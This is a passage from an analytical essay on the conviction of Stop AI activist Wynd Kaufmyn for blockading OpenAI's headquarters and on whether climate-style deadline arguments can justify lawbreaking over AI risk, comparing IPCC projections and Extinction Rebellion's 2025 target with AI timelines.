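On the day Kaufmyn was due in court, Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reported that her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, would argue for the necessity defence. The judge had not yet ruled on it. Kaufmyn expected the trial to last about ten days if he allowed it and less if he did not. She hoped to call OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a witness, although a court had quashed an earlier subpoena in December.

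The jury convicted her on all four counts in June 2026: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with one, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that Judge Michael Begert sentenced her to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven. He ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters and to pay fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service. Mishaan said he had dismissed the charge of interfering with a business because of free speech issues.

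It is unclear whether Begert let the jurors consider necessity. They heard from Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley who has long warned about uncontrolled AI, and his evidence would have been relevant to that defence. ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), an Israeli news report, reports that the jury was not persuaded that her fear justified breaking the law. This could mean that the jurors considered necessity and rejected it, or it could be the journalist's interpretation of a guilty verdict. The District Attorney's announcement covers the chain, the lock and the refusal to move, but does not mention necessity.

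If Begert did exclude the defence, *Hsiung*, a decision of the appeal court whose district includes San Francisco, gave him good grounds. Stop AI had blocked the same company several times, and its members arrived with a chain and a lock, so a judge could easily find that they had planned the protest. *Hsiung* might also explain why Russell could testify even without a necessity defence. One of Kaufmyn's charges was trespass with intent to interfere with a business, and a sincere mistake about the law may be an answer to that kind of charge. Russell could have helped to show that Kaufmyn's fear was sincere and reasonable, but not that she thought the law allowed the blockade.

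### What the jury did not decide

Jurors who find a defendant guilty do not give reasons. These jurors could have believed everything Russell told them and still convicted Kaufmyn, because a true belief that AI is dangerous is not by itself a defence to trespass. If Begert kept necessity from them, they never had to decide whether time was short or whether she had a lawful alternative. Kaufmyn was surprised by the verdict, given Russell's testimony, and said it made her "disappointed in humans", which may be unfair to the jurors. District Attorney Brooke Jenkins claimed too much when she read the verdict as a "resounding message" against protesters who endanger public safety.

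Taylor's case is a good reason not to treat any court's ruling as a moral judgement. In 2020 the Washington court of appeals held that he could not argue necessity for his 45-minute protest in 2016, and in July 2021 the state supreme court held that he could. The higher court read the word "reasonable" differently, which can't have made the protest easier to justify morally.

Unlike a moral critic, a judge also has to consider the next defendant. If necessity excuses a sincere climate activist, it may have to excuse a man who chains a committee room shut to speed up AI cures. A court might therefore choose a strict rule even though it knows it will convict a few people who did the right thing. Brownlee would object, but even a judge who shared her view of a particular protester could think the strict rule safer. The acquittals under Article 11 also do not show that the activists had acted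 as a last resort, because the right to assemble can protect a sit-in that was premature or even silly.

Some of the courts' questions matter more morally than others. If the last chance to prevent a danger really is now, it matters little morally whether the danger is immediate in the Swiss sense. But whether the defendant had an untried remedy matters a great deal, both legally and morally.

After her sentencing, Kaufmyn said that Stop AI was shifting its focus from company executives to the legislators in City Hall, because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies". She especially hoped to win over Rafael Mandelman, president of the city's board of supervisors, whom she had known since her years as a labour organiser. A city supervisor cannot ban AI across the country, but he can introduce a resolution, hold a hearing or call a state senator. A moral critic would want to know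 whether she had asked him to do any of these before February 2025.

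## How climate deadlines have fared outside the courts

Climate activists warned the public that time was running out years before anyone chained an AI company's doors. Some of the climate deadlines have now passed, so we can check whether they were right and whether people who broke the law to meet them got results in time.

### How a range of dates became "12 years"

In October 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, published *Global Warming of 1.5 °C*. The report examined the effects of warming of 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels, the stricter of the two limits in the 2015 Paris Agreement. It estimated that warming had already reached about 1°C and would likely reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if the current rate continued.

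The IPCC did not project an abrupt jump in harm at that temperature. In *Special Report*, a longer summary of the same findings, Allen, Babiker and colleagues (2018) projected that coral reefs would decline by a further 70 to 90 per cent at 1.5°C and by more than 99 per cent at 2°C. They thought that warming of around 1.5 to 2°C could destabilise the Greenland or Antarctic ice sheets, but that the resulting sea level rise would take hundreds to thousands of years.

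Counting from 2018, 2030 was 12 years away and 2052 was 34, and headlines used the smaller number. Watts (2018) opened the Guardian article *We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe, warns UN* with the claim that only a dozen years remained to keep warming to 1.5°C, beyond which the risks would get significantly worse. Only the headline mentioned catastrophe. On the same day, UN secretary-general António Guterres warned in his *Statement by the Secretary-General on the IPCC Special Report* (2018) that "we are running out of time". By the following year, school strikers and supporters of the Green New Deal were saying that the world had 12 years left to avoid disaster, as Wagner and Samaras describe in *Do We Really Have Only 12 Years to Avoid Climate Disaster?*.

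Myles Allen, a lead author on the IPCC report, supported the strikers but objected to the "12 years" slogan. In *Why protesters should be wary of ‘12 years to climate breakdown’ rhetoric*, Allen (2019) thought it was misleading whether it meant that climate chaos would begin after 12 years or that people had 12 years to prevent it. His best estimate for reaching 1.5°C was about 2040. In the scenarios with a reasonable chance of staying below 1.5°C, emissions fell by about half by 2030, so governments had to start cutting them at once.

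Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, trace how a vague treaty promise turned into a countdown. In 1992 governments promised to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate. They later expressed the danger as a temperature limit, and scientists estimated how much carbon dioxide the world could emit before reaching it, an amount they call the carbon budget. Dividing the budget by a year's emissions gives the countdown, which measures how long the world can keep emitting at the same rate before it reaches the limit governments chose. If 160 billion tonnes remained and the world emitted 40 billion a year, the budget would last four years, or eight if emissions halved immediately.

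The IPCC itself came closer to the activists' language in its Sixth Assessment, completed in 2023. The assessment's *Headline Statements* describe, with very high confidence, "a rapidly closing window of opportunity" to secure a liveable future, but give no closing date. They add that if warming passes 1.5°C, the world could gradually lower it again by removing more carbon dioxide from the air than it emits, though some of the harm would be irreversible. This window narrows over decades, but the urgency argument requires one that may close within a few years.

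### Extinction Rebellion and 2025

Extinction Rebellion, which launched in Britain in 2018, demanded that the country reach net-zero carbon emissions by 2025. The philosopher Rupert Read helped to launch the group and became one of its strategists. According to his *2025 is the year Extinction Rebellion demanded we should go zero carbon* (2025), the founders chose the date partly to show that they took the emergency seriously. They also arrived at it by calculating Britain's fair share of the world's remaining emissions, allowing for the country's large historic emissions. The date was a demand about policy, so missing it could not show that the science was wrong.

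The group got some quick results. After its London protests in April 2019, Read was on a team that met the environment secretary, Michael Gove, and Parliament soon backed a motion declaring a climate emergency. In June, Britain wrote a target of net zero by 2050 into law. The protests weren't the only cause of that target, since ministers had asked their official advisers about one in October 2018, before the group launched.

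Support stopped growing that autumn, partly because a few members had disrupted a commuter train in a low-income part of London. In *Emergency action* (2024), Read credits the movement with transforming public awareness of climate change but not with changing policy. That seems slightly harsh given the new law, though the law's target date was 25 years later than the one the protesters wanted.

Britain was still far from net zero at the end of 2025. Its official advisers put it about halfway there in 2024, which Read considers far too generous. In Resilience's *The end of 2025 must be the end of the inane rule* (2025), he called the missed target an "utter failure" and urged campaigners to do much more to prepare for floods, heat and food shortages. He still thought it was not too late to reduce the harm.

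Extinction Rebellion kept the date anyway "to show how much time has been lost". In *It's 2025… now what?* (2025), the group insisted that it had been right to ask for 2025, but now based its argument on temperature. It claimed that each extra tenth of a degree exposes another 100 million people to unliveable heat, so preventing a tenth of a degree can save 100 million lives. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because most people exposed to dangerous heat do not die of it. The environmental writer Mark Lynas had already warned that unverifiable death tolls weaken the intellectual case for climate action without helping the moral one. Lynas (2023) cited a World Health Organization projection of 250,000 deaths a year between 2030 and 2050, and saw no clear death toll above which a form of protest becomes justified.

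The change of argument affects the last-resort test. There is always another tenth of a degree of warming to prevent, so a campaign that aims to prevent each tenth can't easily claim that lawful means will come too late to help. Extinction Rebellion's case for breaking the law now depends mostly on its charge that politicians delayed and denied for years and never really tried.

### The 1.5°C limit in 2026

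The "12 years" slogan has turned out to be roughly right about the date. In June 2026, Euronews' *World's carbon budget will be exhausted in three years* (2026) reported that the world would cross 1.5°C by 2030 at current emissions, which is the earliest year in the IPCC's range and about ten years before Allen's best estimate. In October, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) called a larger overshoot of the limit "imminent and unavoidable" in a summary reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). UNEP was referring to averages over several decades, since 2024 was already more than 1.5°C above the pre-industrial level.

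The slogan was wrong about what the date meant, and governments can still do a great deal to limit warming. According to UNEP's summary, passing 1.5°C does not mark "a single uniform state of risk". In its best remaining scenario, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100. That would require the world to cut emissions by 45 per cent between 2025 and 2035, far more than the 11 to 15 per cent that countries' new pledges would achieve.

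An earlier deadline had ended in much the same way. In 2017 seven prominent figures in climate policy wrote in *Nature* that the Paris goals would become "almost unattainable" if emissions did not start to fall after 2020. When the deadline arrived, Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) asked what campaigners were supposed to do next. Emissions kept rising, and the warning proved about right for the 1.5°C goal. But the 2°C goal and the reasons for pursuing it remained.

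### Scholars who accepted the argument

In *Civil disobedience by scientists helps press for urgent climate action* (2022), Capstick, Thierry and four colleagues argued that climate scientists should break the law peacefully. They wrote that the crisis "more than" meets the last-resort criterion because scientists had warned of it by other means for decades, decision-makers had responded with delay and obfuscation, severe harm had already begun, and little time remained to avoid worse. All six disclosed that they had taken part in such protests and supported groups that organise them.

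A shortage of time is part of this argument but is not sufficient. Capstick and colleagues define last resort as having pursued other avenues, so a movement that had pursued none would fail their test however little time it had.

They also argue that civil disobedience works, citing Parliament's emergency motion and a review of campaigns against fossil fuel projects around the world. The review found that civil disobedience improved the chances of success beyond what other tactics achieved. This is useful evidence, but the finding may not apply to a campaign against a whole technology, because people who oppose one mine or pipeline have a site they can obstruct.

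Bamford (2023) argues in *Can Climate Civil Disobedience be Justified?* that lawbreaking becomes easier to justify as emissions rise and governments keep doing less than they reasonably could. He thinks the climate case has passed the point at which lawbreaking is justified, though he accepts that others may put that point elsewhere. Bamford gives most weight to the years governments have already wasted, while an AI protester with a three-year forecast is counting the years that remain. On his account, a young movement would have much less to justify its lawbreaking.

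Bamford's answer to uncertainty helps the AI protester more. Climate models give a range of outcomes, but he says that we have to act on the best information available, and that sceptics should publish better models if they have them. She can say the same, but the sceptics in her case have published serious arguments for slower change, so she can't dismiss them as Bamford dismisses people who spread misleading claims on social media. He also holds that civil disobedience is justified only if we expect it to work, and leaves open whether it will.

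### Objections to deadlines

Asayama and colleagues, including the Cambridge geographer Mike Hulme, accept that climate change is serious but think deadlines are self-defeating. A countdown suggests that disaster will strike when time runs out, while most of the damage is likely to be gradual and intermittent. If the date passes without an obvious disaster, the public may decide that scientists raised a false alarm. They expect the message to reach mainly people who are already worried, and to alienate others whose support any lasting policy needs. They also fear that governments could use talk of an emergency to justify authoritarian rule, or risky schemes to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight.

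They also predicted that policymakers under pressure from a deadline might extend it, for instance by letting temperatures overshoot the limit for a time. This has largely happened. UNEP now measures progress against a scenario that includes such an overshoot, though it has openly admitted that the old goal is lost.

It is too early to judge the warning about crying wolf, because the dates that have passed were mostly deadlines for governments, which missed them. A fairer test will come around 2030, when people who grew up with the slogan find out what 1.5°C of warming is like. Allen doubted that it would feel like Armageddon to most of them, and asked what they would think then. He preferred to call climate change "a festering injustice", and pointed out that opponents of slavery did not need to declare an emergency or set a tolerable number of slaves to make their case.

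Asayama and colleagues wanted the IPCC to challenge the 12-year claim publicly and called its silence irresponsible. AI forecasters have a similar responsibility to speak up if protesters treat the most likely year for a milestone as the date after which nothing can help.

In *Resistance against climate injustice beyond civil disobedience?* (Justice Everywhere), Christian Baatz, a philosopher at Kiel University, accepts civil disobedience by groups such as Extinction Rebellion but rejects most covert or violent resistance. He argues that emissions fall because of regulation and divestment, and that sabotage would drive away the political majorities that regulation needs. He adds that climate activism "is not about protecting people from imminent threats".

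In a reply to a reader, Baatz accepts the philosopher Simon Caney's distinction between victims and people who act on their behalf. Victims may resist even when they are unlikely to succeed, as long as they put only small burdens on others, while people acting for them should care almost entirely about results. An AI protester might answer that she is a victim. Someone who expects AI to kill her within three years has a better claim to be one than a comfortable European who worries about the climate in 30 years. But Baatz thinks that future victims should also care about results, for their own sake. A blockade that turned legislators against a ban would make the protester's own death more likely.

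### Whether there is time for disobedience

The political theorist Erin Pineda (2022), in *Disobedience*, asks whether a world on fire has time for disobedience at all. She is sympathetic to climate protest but thinks some of its leaders treat it as a shortcut. Roger Hallam, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, claimed that if 3.5 per cent of the population mobilised, a government would probably collapse or make major changes within a couple of weeks. Andreas Malm, who wrote *How to Blow Up a Pipeline*, criticises Hallam's faith in nonviolence and recommends sabotage as well. Both men argue that earlier movements could afford to wait and the climate movement can't. Pineda sees this as despair, a belief that no time is left for politics and only a technique can help.

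She replies that disobedience has to disrupt normal life enough to force a response, and also persuade people to see the problem differently and join in. Too much disruption causes a backlash, and too little is easy to ignore. Getting the balance right takes years of organising alongside unions, election campaigns and people who draft policy. Stop AI has the same 3.5 per cent target, so it too would need a long campaign, whatever its forecast.

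On whether there is enough time, Pineda answers that "there has to be, even if there is not", which is honest but no comfort to someone with a three-year forecast. If disobedience takes as long as ordinary politics, a very short window is a reason to doubt that either will work in time.

Read takes it as settled that people had a right to disobey over the climate because conventional methods had failed, but he now calls the idea that desperate times require desperate tactics "invalid". He argues that people should do whatever is most effective, and he thinks that in Britain since 2019 this has been lawful, moderate action by very large numbers of people. He cites a 2023 YouGov poll in which only 17 per cent of adults, and 21 per cent of those aged 18 to 24, had a positive opinion of Just Stop Oil, which was known for disrupting the public. An unpopular group can still win a change in policy,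 so the poll doesn't prove that its protests backfired. Read's better point is that advocates of civil resistance usually compare it with violence and hardly ever with a mass lawful campaign, and Stop AI makes the same comparison.

Read also suggests that a lawful mass campaign may work especially well after some disobedience has forced a national conversation. The last-resort test requires protesters to try lawful means first, but AI protesters could use Read's suggestion to defend a few early blockades. They would have to show that disobedience was still needed to force that conversation, and about two-thirds of Americans already tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast.

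### Climate and AI compared

AI protesters lack the climate movement's long record of failed appeals. Governments have met every year since 1995 to discuss the climate, as Pineda notes, and emissions are still rising. AI campaigners have been appealing to governments for only a few years, and three American states have already passed AI laws. This makes the case for unlawful AI protest much weaker under any version of the last-resort test that relies on evidence of an immovable majority. AI protesters can fairly reply that a danger expected in five years leaves no time for 30 years of failed appeals. That explains why their record is short, but it doesn't show that officials won't listen.

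AI protesters also have a weaker forecast than climate protesters. Scientists can measure warming, and governments approved the IPCC's summary of what it means, whereas experts still dispute AI timelines. Even so, the IPCC gave a 22-year range, and slogan writers, not the IPCC, turned its first year into a final deadline. With an equally official report on AI, protesters would probably still have to make the same leap from when AI will arrive to when it will be too late to act. However, the early end of the IPCC's range now looks about right, which helps AI protesters by showing that critics can't dismiss an early date just because most estimates are later.

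The AI argument is stronger than the climate one if humans could lose control of AI suddenly and permanently. Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C* gives UNEP's estimate that every five years of emissions at the current level adds about 0.1°C to peak warming, so a year's delay adds about 0.02°C. That extra warming will hurt people, but a climate law passed a year late still prevents most of the harm it would have prevented on time, whereas a ban on self-improving AI passed a month after the loss of control may prevent nothing.

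The contrast is only partial, because the IPCC thinks that abrupt and irreversible climate changes become more likely as the world warms, and people who expect AI to spread slowly think that its harms will also build up gradually. Climate activists can also show the public floods and heatwaves that have already happened, while AI protesters might have nothing comparable to show before a sudden loss of control.

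Climate dates are easier to check than AI dates. Anyone can compare the temperature record with the IPCC's range, and Britain's emissions with Extinction Rebellion's target. But some AI dates can be checked even sooner. A forecast that AI will replace human researchers in 2027, for example, will be proved right or wrong within about 13 months. This helps AI protesters if the forecast comes true, but if it doesn't, they could be accused of raising a false alarm much earlier than climate activists, especially since forecasters have already moved their dates by years in both directions.

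The date on which the window closes is much harder to check, which weakens the AI argument because the protesters rely on that date. If they win a ban, nobody will find out what would have happened without it. Wynd Kaufmyn warned a year ago of possible extinction within one to three years. Surviving the first year is only weak evidence against her warning, because even if the risk that year had been 10 per cent, the chance of survival would have been 90 per cent.
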